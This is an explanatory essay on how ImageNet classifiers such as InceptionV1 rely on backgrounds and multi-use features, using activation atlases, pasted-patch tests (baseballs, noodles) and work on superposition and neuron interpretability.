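For the fireboat on the river, the windows favor "streetcar" by 1, but the water favors "fireboat" by 3.5 and the crane by another 1.5. The windows still help, because they raise "fireboat" above the many classes unrelated to windows, such as "seashore". The background then decides between the two remaining classes. The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer for the fireboat in front of buildings and the streetcar beside the harbor. InceptionV1 may not make these mistakes, because its later layers do not simply add features up.

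### Is this a fault?

According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, people can use the method to discover "places where the network is relying on spurious correlations". The fireboat map could be read as such a discovery. The link between water and the label fits the definition of a spurious correlation, because water doesn't make a boat a fireboat, and a fireboat in dry dock is still a fireboat.

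Carter and colleagues called the pattern "entirely reasonable", and they later used the fireboat to illustrate how understanding a network can build confidence in it as well as reveal problems. They wrote that they had cherry-picked the examples in the streetcar comparison for brevity. They pasted pictures into photos to change the label for other pairs of classes, but didn't run that test on fireboats and streetcars.

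Using water as evidence is sensible because fireboats are usually on water and streetcars rarely are. A person looking at a blurry row of windows would use the background too. This becomes a fault when the background outweighs or replaces clear evidence from the object. For example, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), an older classifier that was not a neural network almost always predicted "boat" from water at the bottom of the photo. A neural network in the same comparison relied mostly on the objects.

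Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from running together three claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Claim about water | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes to "fireboat" | Replace the water in photos of fireboats with a neutral background | The "fireboat" logit falls, even if the label stays the same |
| It is needed | Make the same edit in photos that the classifier labels correctly | The label becomes wrong |
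| It misleads | Put water behind streetcars | The label changes to "fireboat" |

The filtered map is evidence only that water contributes, and it estimates that contribution rather than measuring it. In the invented example, water contributes 2.5 to "fireboat" but isn't needed, since the fireboat keeps its label on a plain background. Water still misleads the classifier when it appears behind a streetcar.

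All of these experiments need a control for the editing itself, and *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) has a good one. It used 23,176 composites of birds on land or water backgrounds to measure how much changing the background shifted a model's preference for its original answer. In three vision-language models (models trained to match images with text), switching to the other type of background shifted this preference 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. So the type of background matters, but a new background of the same type still has well over half the effect.

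Erasing an object to measure the effect of the background alone has a similar problem. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) erased objects from 100 photos and tested whether 30 vision-language models still reported them. In 20 of the photos, an object detector could still find the erased object, perhaps from traces such as a shadow. Excluding these photos lowered the average score for reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228.

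### Experiments that change the background

No published experiment seems to have tried this with fireboats, but many have used other objects. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photos into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "vehicle" and "fish", and called the result ImageNet-9. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photos.

Xiao and colleagues trained models on backgrounds alone, and these models labeled about 40–50% of test photos correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of usable information, but this result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. To test that, the researchers compared classifiers' accuracy when objects appeared on backgrounds from their own class and on backgrounds from a random class. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points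 less accurate on the random backgrounds, and those trained on only the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate.

The comparison with same-class backgrounds is important because pasting alone lowers accuracy considerably. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, labeled 96.2% of the original photos correctly, 82.3% of the composites with same-class backgrounds, and 76.3% of the composites with random backgrounds. About 70% of the total drop in accuracy therefore occurred even when the background came from the right class.

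To estimate how often a classifier needs the background, Xiao and colleagues counted the photos it labeled correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was placed on a random background. These made up about 35% of the test set. This is probably an overestimate, since the classifier would also have mislabeled some of them on another background from the right class.

Their evidence that backgrounds can mislead is stronger. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made the classifier output the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most harmful background for each object. But some backgrounds caused errors on many objects, and the most effective one from an insect photo made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. In ordinary photos, by contrast, the real background rarely caused an error that a random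 one would have avoided.

Training a classifier on images with random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on such images but less accurate on the original photos. This is expected if backgrounds are normally useful evidence. Removing the dependence on backgrounds may therefore lower the classifier's score on the standard test.

### Newer models

Newer training methods have not made the problem go away. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, trained three image encoders on about 92 million pairs of images and captions, then trained a simple classifier on top of each with the original ImageNet-9 photos. Two of the encoders used established methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP, and the third used a new method, LeVLJEPA. Here are their results next to those for ResNet-50:

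| Model | Original photos | Same-class background | Random background | Gap between backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their new method is less sensitive to backgrounds, because it loses the least accuracy relative to the original photos. That comparison includes accuracy lost to the pasting itself. The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds is a better measure, and by that measure the new method is no better than SigLIP.

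A gap in accuracy still doesn't show how the background caused the errors. *DECAF* (You, 2026) audited 72 models on ImageNet-9 and distinguished several reactions to a changed background, including losing a correct prediction and switching to the class that usually goes with the new background. It then compared cases in which the model's score reacted about equally strongly but the behavior differed. The size of the reaction alone identified a behavior that had actually occurred only 35.0% of the time. Also considering whether the reaction agreed with the background's final effect raised this to 96.4%.

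Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, give a more concrete reason for caution. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, producing 33,000 images. A version of CLIP was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photos. Its accuracy barely fell for some classes but dropped by more than 50 points for others.

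They then hid one region of each image at a time to find out which region had caused the model's error. The background caused 15.6% of the errors on the edited images, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photos. Confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, was much more common. These percentages are rough because they depend on automatic tools for separating object from background and for judging which classes look alike. But even if the background's true share were twice as high, most of the errors would have other causes.

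Across the 18 CLIP and SigLIP models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the background accounted for 14–36% of errors on the images with new settings, and for 28–51% when the objects were also made smaller. This makes sense if a classifier adds up evidence, because a smaller object provides less of it and the background then has more influence on the result.

The most careful recent measurements for ordinary ImageNet classifiers are from Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photos, scaled them to the same size, and pasted each onto plain gray and onto eight kinds of background. Half of a group of 40 classifiers then served to measure how each background changed accuracy relative to gray. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

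| Object | Clouds | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Bus | −6.0 | −9.7 | −13.9 |
| Train | −1.8 | −3.8 | +1.3 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

None of the 64 combinations was more than 1.3 points better than gray, so these classifiers don't need a typical background, at least for large, clearly visible objects. An unsuitable background can do a lot of harm, but how much depends heavily on the object.

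To check that the effect wasn't peculiar to certain classifiers or photos, Li used the same half of the classifiers to choose the most harmful way of giving each object a different background, then tested the other half on this arrangement with new photos. Li kept only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds, which largely rules out pasting itself as the cause of the errors. Their average accuracy was 50.3% with random arrangements and 43.7% with the harmful one. Most of the difference came from a few objects, especially airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. The difference was largest for the classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy, so better classifiers do seem to depend less on backgrounds.

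None of the eight objects was a boat, and Li counted only the scores for those eight. A truck on the sea therefore could not have received a label like "fireboat", and the drop of 21.4 points doesn't show whether the water counted as evidence for a boat. The closest objects to a streetcar were probably the bus and the train. If water and buildings affected them as they seem to affect streetcars, both should do worse on the sea than in front of buildings. Trains did, by about 5 points, but buses did about 4 points better on the sea.

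## Scuba divers and white sharks: one detector for two different things

The "fireboat" filter dims the irrelevant cells of an atlas, but each remaining cell is still an average of all the vectors that UMAP put there, including some that may have little to do with fireboats. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also describes a more thorough method, which removes the irrelevant vectors first and builds a new atlas, called a class activation atlas, from the rest. When Carter and colleagues compared pairs of classes this way, they found an error that came from a single detector responding to two different things because they look alike, rather than from backgrounds.

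### Choosing which vectors to keep

One way to make a class activation atlas is to filter by rank. For "snorkel", this keeps a vector only if its attribution to "snorkel" is higher than to any other class. The atlas that Carter and colleagues made with this filter shows ocean, underwater scenes and colorful masks. But snorkelers often appear with fish, and the filter removes a fish vector if it supports another class more strongly. Filtering by magnitude instead keeps every vector with a large attribution to "snorkel", whatever else it supports. One can also combine the two filters.

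Here is how they would treat four invented vectors, if "large" means at least 1:

| Vector | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept by rank | Kept by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful mask | 3.0 | 2.0 ("scuba diver") | Yes | Yes |
| Plain blue water | 0.4 | 0.3 ("seashore") | Yes | No |
| Fish | 1.5 | 2.5 ("coral reef") | No | Yes |
| Dog fur | 0.0 | 2.0 ("Labrador retriever") | No | No |

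Each filter can hide a fault. Filtering by magnitude removes the plain blue water, but faint evidence adds up when it covers much of a photo. At mixed5b, water at 30 of the 49 positions would contribute 12 to the "snorkel" logit, while a mask at two positions would contribute 6. Filtering by rank removes any feature that mainly belongs to another class, but those features matter most when looking for strange evidence. The baseball that Carter and colleagues found in their atlas for "great white shark" supports "baseball" most strongly, so a strict rank filter would have removed it.

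Carter and colleagues arranged the remaining vectors with t-SNE because it generally gave better results than UMAP for single classes. They suspected this was because the data are much sparser. Each vector has only one top class, so filtering a million vectors by rank leaves an average of 1,000 per class, or 2.5 per cell on a 20 × 20 grid. UMAP clumps points more tightly, so it would probably crowd these into a few cells and leave most of the map empty. With either method, small samples also make the averages noisier and the apparent groups less trustworthy.

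Google's announcement of the method shows several other class activation atlases. The one for "red fox" has pointy ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also wooded and snowy backgrounds. The one for "ibex", a wild goat, has horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. The one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably because the plant has purple blossoms. Most of this is unsurprising, and the backgrounds are evidence for these classes in the same way that water is evidence for a fireboat.

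### Plotting two classes together

Comparing two of these atlases side by side is difficult, because t-SNE arranges each one separately. Carter and colleagues therefore combined pairs of related classes in a single plot. They kept the vectors that matter by magnitude, then placed each one horizontally according to the difference between its attributions to the two classes. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the horizontal position of a vector $h$ is

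$$x(h) = a_{\text{scuba}}(h) - a_{\text{snorkel}}(h),$$

where $a$ is the attribution. Vectors on the right favor "scuba diver" and vectors on the left favor "snorkel". t-SNE determines only the vertical position, so that similar vectors lie at similar heights.

Unlike either axis of an ordinary atlas, the horizontal axis has a definite meaning. The ratio between the softmax probabilities of two classes is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. Adding evidence with $x = 2$ to a photo therefore makes "scuba diver" about 7.4 times as likely relative to "snorkel". Evidence that adds 5 to both logits has $x = 0$ and leaves the ratio unchanged, although it may be the main reason that the classifier considers either class at all. The plot is thus a poor guide to what the network needs to recognize a diver, but a good guide to what might turn one label into the other. (Before mixed5b,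 the attributions are estimates, and so are the positions on the plot.)

The plot shows clear tubes and bird-like creatures on the "snorkel" side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the "scuba diver" side.

### Air tanks and steam locomotives

Oddly, the vector for the round metallic picture also has a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". To test whether the picture mattered, Carter and colleagues pasted a similar one into an ImageNet photo labeled "snorkel". The network's classification changed from "snorkel" to "scuba diver". They concluded that the network seems to use its steam locomotive detectors to identify air tanks, and called such detectors multi-use features.

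The explanation makes sense, since the front of a locomotive's boiler and the end of an air tank are both round and metallic. It also means the network has learned something sensible about divers. An air tank distinguishes scuba diving from snorkeling, so it is much better evidence of a scuba diver than water is of a fireboat. But the detector isn't specific enough to respond only to tanks.

The shark-like creatures on the same side of the plot probably have a different explanation. Scuba divers may appear with sharks more often than snorkelers do, and if so, the network has learned a correlation in the photos. The plot alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A pasted shark and a pasted locomotive could both change "snorkel" to "scuba diver" for unrelated reasons.

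### Baseballs and sharks

The class activation atlas for "great white shark" contains the expected water and triangular fins, but also a picture that looks like a baseball. Carter and colleagues found this picture again when they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale". They think the same detector responds to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. At layer mixed5b, the cell supports many ball classes, "baseball" most strongly.

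They then pasted a baseball into a photo of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They wrote that this closely followed the pattern of the locomotive case.

A simplified example with invented logits shows how a baseball can first make the network report a shark. Suppose that each position the baseball covers at mixed5b adds 0.9 to the "baseball" logit and 0.4 to the "great white shark" logit, and does not change the "grey whale" logit.

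| Positions covered (of 49) | "Grey whale" | "Great white shark" | "Baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **10** | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | **10.6** | 7.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 13.8 | **14.8** |

The baseball always adds more to the score for "baseball" than to the score for "great white shark". But "great white shark" starts with a higher score, because the photo already contains the sea and a large gray animal, and it has the highest score when the baseball covers between 3 and 9 positions. In a photo of a kitchen, both wrong classes might start at 4, so "baseball" would be ahead at every size. The trick therefore probably needs a photo that already resembles the target class, as well as a detector with two uses. The patch must also be the right size, which is one reason a single successful example shows little about how often the method works.

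In the actual network, the patch also covers part of the whale, which could account for some of the effect. Carter and colleagues controlled for this with patches of random noise when they later tested their patches on many photos.

### What the baseball test leaves open

The test shows that a baseball can favor "great white shark" over "grey whale". It doesn't show that teeth and stitching are the reason. The cell's support for all sorts of balls is slightly awkward for that explanation, because most balls have no red stitching. Perhaps the network responds to something round and white, or to a sharp edge against the water. Several further edits could separate these possibilities:

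- Paste in a baseball without its stitching, or a ball of a different kind.
- Paste in red stitching on a flat white surface.
- Cover the mouth in photos of great white sharks, and check whether the "great white shark" logit falls by more than it does when the cover hides an equal area of skin.
- Paste an open shark's mouth into photos of baseball games, and check whether the "baseball" logit rises.

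The last edit would be particularly informative. If the same detector serves both classes, the confusion should work in both directions.

Another uncertainty concerns the word "detector". A cell in an atlas represents the average of many activation vectors, so it is a direction in the layer's space and not a neuron. Two very different arrangements of neurons could produce the baseball result, as in these invented networks with two neurons each (ignoring the division by 49):

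| | Weight for "great white shark" | Activation for a baseball | Activation for a shark's mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, neuron 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Network A, neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Network B, neuron 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Network B, neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

In both networks, the baseball and the mouth each contribute 2 to "great white shark". In network A, one neuron responds to both, so it is natural to call it a shared detector. In network B, each neuron responds to only one of them, but the baseball neuron has a weight for "great white shark" that it shouldn't have. A baseball would fool both networks, and their atlases could look the same.

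This would be fairly easy to check at mixed5b. One could multiply each of the 1,024 numbers in the baseball vector by its weight for "great white shark", do the same for vectors from photos of sharks' mouths, and compare which neurons account for most of each total. If they are mostly the same, the network resembles network A.

### Resemblance instead of correlation

OpenAI distinguishes networks that rely on spurious correlations from those in which "re-using a feature between two classes leads to strange bugs". Its example of a spurious correlation is a classifier that treats noodles as evidence of a wok, because the two often appear together in photos. A network can reuse a feature for sharks and baseballs even if no photo contains both. OpenAI also found that attacks exploiting reused features are often more effective, with some succeeding up to 93% of the time.

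With enough labels for the contents of the training photos, one could find the noodles without looking inside the network, by counting which objects appear with each class. But presumably almost no shark photos contain baseballs, so finding the baseball requires examining the network or trying a very large number of pasted objects. This is arguably the best argument for the atlas in these examples, because few people would have thought of trying a baseball.

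The difference also affects how the network can be repaired. Adding photos of noodles in frying pans should weaken the link between noodles and woks. The shark photos have no equally obvious gap. Fixing that error would require photos that train the network to distinguish baseballs from sharks' mouths, such as photos of whales next to baseballs, and such photos are rare.

Ordinary training does very little to fix the overlap. With the standard loss function for classifiers, a training photo pushes down the logit of each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. Suppose a photo of a baseball gives "baseball" a logit of 14 and "great white shark" a logit of 7. The shark's probability is then at most about 0.09%, so the push is less than a five-hundredth of what it would be at 50%. That logit is far too high for a photo without a shark, but "baseball" is so far ahead that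 the prediction doesn't change. The excess can change the prediction only in a photo where the leading classes have similar logits, such as one of a grey whale at sea.

Multi-use features can therefore persist in a network that labels nearly all its training photos correctly. The training photos still influence which features have several uses. If they included many close-ups of stitching and teeth under different labels, the network would probably learn separate detectors. But the confusion occurs because two things look alike to the network, and people may not notice the resemblance until they see it in an atlas. People are also good at finding resemblances afterwards, which is another reason to test the explanation about teeth separately from the baseball.

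### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers knew before 2019 that a single neuron could respond to different things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Anthropic (2023) calls neurons that respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs polysemantic. This category is broader than multi-use features because the inputs need not look alike.

The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network represents features as combinations of neurons, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature gets one of these nearly perpendicular directions, the features interfere slightly, but this rarely matters as long as most features are absent from any given patch of a photo. Each neuron then takes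 part in many features and appears to respond to unrelated things.

Superposition could also explain the baseball result. The directions for baseballs and sharks' mouths might overlap only because the network lacks the space to keep them separate, in which case the resemblance between stitching and teeth would be a coincidence. If superposition were the usual cause, we would expect many overlaps between things that look nothing alike. Carter and colleagues' two cases both involve a plausible resemblance, but two hand-picked cases can't show whether superposition is the usual cause.

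### Splitting neurons into features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. They are small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. The autoencoder has more features than the layer has neurons, but a penalty or a fixed limit ensures that only a few are active for any one vector.

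Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, up to mixed3b, using 5 billion activation vectors. One neuron in mixed3b detected boundaries and responded more strongly when there was fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. It also found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered, which suggests that the layer represents some features only through combinations of neurons.

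The most relevant case for multi-use features is a neuron in mixed3b that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on the number and strength of active features. The combined feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This is some evidence that the neuron combined two separate features, but it also shows that the result can depend on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not estimate how many neurons split this way.

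*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The autoencoders had 16 features for every neuron, with 32 active at a time, and found features such as animals facing left, animals facing right, and particular kinds of dog. Bozoukov trained them on only the ten longest activation vectors in each photo, since most vectors come from backgrounds. This saves computation but makes the method less suitable for finding spurious features, many of which are in the background.

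Neither paper includes the baseball or the locomotive. A sparse autoencoder trained on mixed5b activations would be a natural way to revisit them. If it learned separate features for baseballs and sharks' mouths, researchers could test which of these the "great white shark" logit depends on. If it learned one feature for both, even with many features available, that would be evidence that the network treats them as the same thing.

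### The return to single neurons

The standard view is that superposition makes neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gave this view in November 2026. A month earlier, Cammarata had argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped establish the original view. With Chris Olah, Cammarata had found the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons.

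The essay accepts that the late layers of the original InceptionV1 are messy. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. With later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for specific kinds.

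Coarse neurons fit the locomotive case well. A network without room for separate detectors might use one for round metal objects in general and rely on later computation to distinguish between them. Only a weighted sum follows mixed5b, so a coarse neuron there would directly support several classes. Multi-use features would then be a predictable result of limited detail, and one would expect them to involve things that look alike.

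Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations count. A project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier language model. Better models and tools probably explain part of the difference, but the definition of "interpretable" also seems to matter a lot.

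Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another language model more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each neuron, they traced which other neurons drive it and which use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one overwhelmingly more important than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic. This supports Cammarata's claim, but it isn't independent evidence, because Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all from the interpretability company Goodfire.

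*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides independent evidence by examining what a neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has a single use in the output because it adds the name "John" in both cases.

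If the baseball detector is a single neuron, it fails this output test because it supports both "baseball" and "great white shark" when it fires. This is why a baseball can produce the wrong label. A neuron that fires for two unrelated things but always supports the same class would be harmless when both things are good evidence for that class. Shone and Dunlap's measure is therefore more useful for finding attacks than a list of what makes a neuron fire. However, their low figure comes from language models, and nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for InceptionV1.

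Other work suggests that single neurons are at least a reasonable place to look. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neuron-based explanations can be as sparse as those that use sparse autoencoders. But even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a complete explanation of one output may involve too many neurons for a person to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), replying to Cammarata in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons must stay active for each token, or piece of text, to keep a language model's predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply doesn't test the 90% figure.

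Even a small share of neurons with several uses could allow many attacks on an image classifier. If 3% of the neurons at mixed5b supported unrelated classes, that would be about 30 neurons, each with weights for all 1,000 classes, and an attacker needs only one useful combination. In an arrangement like network B, a baseball could also produce the label "great white shark" without any neuron having two uses. Testing Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 on the same photo with the same baseball pasted in would help distinguish these possibilities. If the output were still "great white shark", easily interpretable neurons would not be enough to prevent the error.

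## Frying pan and wok: noodles, and the test of hand-made patches on 1,000 images

The baseball and the steam locomotive probably fooled InceptionV1 because they look like something it uses to recognize sharks and divers. Carter and colleagues also plotted "frying pan" against "wok" and found an error that seems to have a different cause. Much of the plot is sensible, and OpenAI notes that the frying pans look more squarish and the woks rounder and deeper. But the food also differs, and some pictures on the "wok" side resemble noodles. The activations behind these pictures have a strong attribution to "carbonara", the ImageNet class for a pasta dish.

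Carter and colleagues then pasted a picture of noodles into a photo labeled "frying pan". The noodles weakened the original classification less than the earlier patches had, which they thought made sense because the noodle pictures lie closer to the center of the plot.

Near the center, the evidence for the two classes mostly cancels out. A larger patch would add more, but it could also produce the label "carbonara", just as a larger baseball produced "baseball". Suppose that each position the noodles cover at mixed5b adds 0.35 to "frying pan", 0.5 to "wok" and 0.9 to "carbonara". Here is what happens to the logits of two invented photos:

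| Photo | Positions covered (of 49) | "Frying pan" | "Wok" | "Carbonara" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **11** | 10 | 5 |
| A | 10 | 14.5 | **15** | 14 |
| A | 14 | 15.9 | 17 | **17.6** |
| B | 0 | **11** | 9 | 5 |
| B | 10 | **14.5** | 14 | 14 |
| B | 14 | 15.9 | 16 | **17.6** |

In photo A, the label is "wok" when the noodles cover between 7 and 12 positions. In photo B, no patch size produces "wok", because "carbonara" overtakes "frying pan" before "wok" does. The two photos differ by only one logit before the noodles are added.

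### Counting noodles

Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set contained more photos of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. They didn't report a count, although counting wouldn't take long. Each class has about 1,300 training photos, so at three seconds per photo, one person could check both classes in a little over two hours.

Suppose this person found noodles in 260 of the wok photos (20%) and 65 of the frying pan photos (5%). Noodles would then be four times as common with woks, so seeing them should multiply the odds of a wok by four, a logit shift of ln 4, or about 1.4, toward "wok". If a classifier initially gave a photo a 10% chance of showing a wok and a 90% chance of showing a frying pan, the noodles should raise the chance of a wok to 31%, which isn't enough to change the label. This treats the noodles as independent of the other evidence, which is only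 roughly true. If pasted noodles shifted the network's logits by 3, the network would be relying on them more than its training photos justify. A count would therefore test the suspicion and indicate how much noodles should affect the classification.

If noodles were equally common in both classes, the suspicion would be wrong. The network might instead be confusing noodles with something else that often appears in woks, such as shredded vegetables, which would make this case similar to the baseball case.

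A clear imbalance would support the suspicion but wouldn't prove that the imbalance caused the error. To test that, one could remove about 205 of the wok photos with noodles, which would bring their share down to 5%, and retrain the network. As a control, one could train a second network after removing 205 wok photos without noodles instead. If pasted noodles lost their effect only in the first network, the imbalance would be the cause.

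The count would also show which images have frying pans with noodles and which have woks without them, allowing a simpler test that needs no pasted patches. If the network relies on noodles, it should mislabel both groups unusually often.

ImageNet's original labels can't provide the count, because each photo has only one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the 50,000 validation photos and found that 33.3% show objects from more than one ImageNet class. But the validation set has only 50 photos per class, and its photos differ systematically from the training photos, which are the ones that matter here. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to label every region of the 1.28 million training photos. These labels could give a first estimate, with "carbonara" standing in for noodles, but someone would need to check them by hand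 because the classifier might itself use a wok as evidence for noodles.

In a similar case, *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) analyzed a classifier's results for "soup bowl" and inspected the training photos, most of which show bowls filled with food. It concluded from both that the classifier had mostly learned to detect a soup bowl with food in it.

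*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) also provides some evidence about woks, from another network. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers whether the features that activate certain neurons belong to the main object, a separate object or the background. For one neuron linked to "wok", most workers chose a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi then took the 65 wok photos that activated this neuron most and added noise to the regions it responded to. ResNet-50's accuracy on these photos fell by 46 percentage points, or 30 photos. For a neuron that responded to the wok itself, a similar total amount of noise lowered accuracy by only 3 points, or two photos.

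This suggests that classifiers trained on ImageNet recognize woks largely by what is in or around them, which makes the noodle explanation considerably more plausible. But it doesn't show that the separate object or background was noodles. The effect is also probably smaller on a typical wok photo, because these 65 were the ones in which the feature was strongest.

OpenAI compared the noodle error to problems of fairness and bias, because the network had picked up something "correlated, but not causal, with the correct answer". Similarly, if most training photos for an occupation show men, a classifier could use gender as evidence for the occupation.

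### Ten patches on 1,000 photos

To see how often such patches work, Carter and colleagues ran a larger test on their three class pairs: "snorkel" to "scuba diver", "grey whale" to "great white shark", and "frying pan" to "wok". For each pair, they tested ten patches, including the one already shown, on 1,000 training photos of the source class, roughly three-quarters of the total.

The patches changed the label to the target class for about 2 in 5 photos. With the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. OpenAI reports a rate of 45% for noodles, compared with up to 93% for patches that exploit reused features.

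With 1,000 photos, the margin of error for one patch is only about 3 percentage points, and the differences between patches and between class pairs matter much more. If one patch in a set of ten succeeded 93% of the time and the average was 40%, the other nine averaged 34%. A new patch for the same pair could do far better or worse than 40%, and three pairs are too few to predict the rate for a fourth.

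The noodle patch's 45% success rate is surprisingly high, given that Carter and colleagues described the patch as less effective. This may be because frying pans and woks look so similar that many photos of frying pans need only a small push toward "wok", while a whale photo might need a larger one. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the network relies on a feature. The average change in the difference between the two logits would be better.

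### The best of four corners

Choosing the best corner improved the success rate only slightly, which suggests that a patch's outcomes in the four corners of a photo are not independent. If they were independent, and the patch succeeded 40% of the time in any given corner, the chance that all four fail would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the best corner would succeed 87% of the time. Choosing the best size as well should raise this further, but the actual rate was about 50%.

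So the outcomes are far from independent, and the same photos must resist the patch again and again. If 40% is the average over the four corners, the photos that are vulnerable in at least one corner are vulnerable in about 80% of the corners. The other half resist in all four. (This assumes that the best corner could differ from photo to photo. If it was the same for all of them, the comparison with 87% doesn't apply.)

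One would expect this pattern if the network adds up evidence. After mixed5b, it averages over all positions, so noodles in the top left should count about as much as noodles in the bottom right, apart from edge effects and whatever the patch covers. The rest of the photo varies. In some photos, like photo A, "wok" is close behind the top label before the patch is added. In others, like photo B, no amount of noodles produces the label "wok".

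This explanation would be easy to check by sorting the 1,000 photos by the difference between the two logits before the patch is added. If it is right, the patch should succeed on nearly all photos with a small difference and almost none with a large one. If success is unrelated to the difference, something else would have to explain the resistant photos, such as the patch matching their lighting or scale poorly.

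### Controls, photos and class pairs

Carter and colleagues used random-noise patches, which are a necessary control for the effect of covering part of an image, but noise differs from noodles in many ways. A photo of noodles may also include a round dish, steam or a dark background, and the dish alone could push the classifier toward "wok". Better controls would be the same dish with other food in it, and a close-up of noodles without a dish.

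Another useful control is to paste in a picture of the target class. If a small wok in the corner produced the label "wok" only 45% of the time, noodles would work as well as an actual wok, which would be striking. If the small wok always worked, noodles would be fairly weak evidence. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, later included a control of this kind, using patches cut from photos of the target class. They also subtracted the share of photos that the network had assigned to the target class before the attack. The subtraction matters for classes as similar as frying pans and woks. If the network already labeled 8% of the frying pans as woks, a rate of 45% after the attack would mean that the noodles changed the label of only about 37%.

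Labeling errors could have a similar effect. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong. If the training labels are wrong about as often, some of the 1,000 "frying pan" photos may show woks, for which "wok" would be the correct label.

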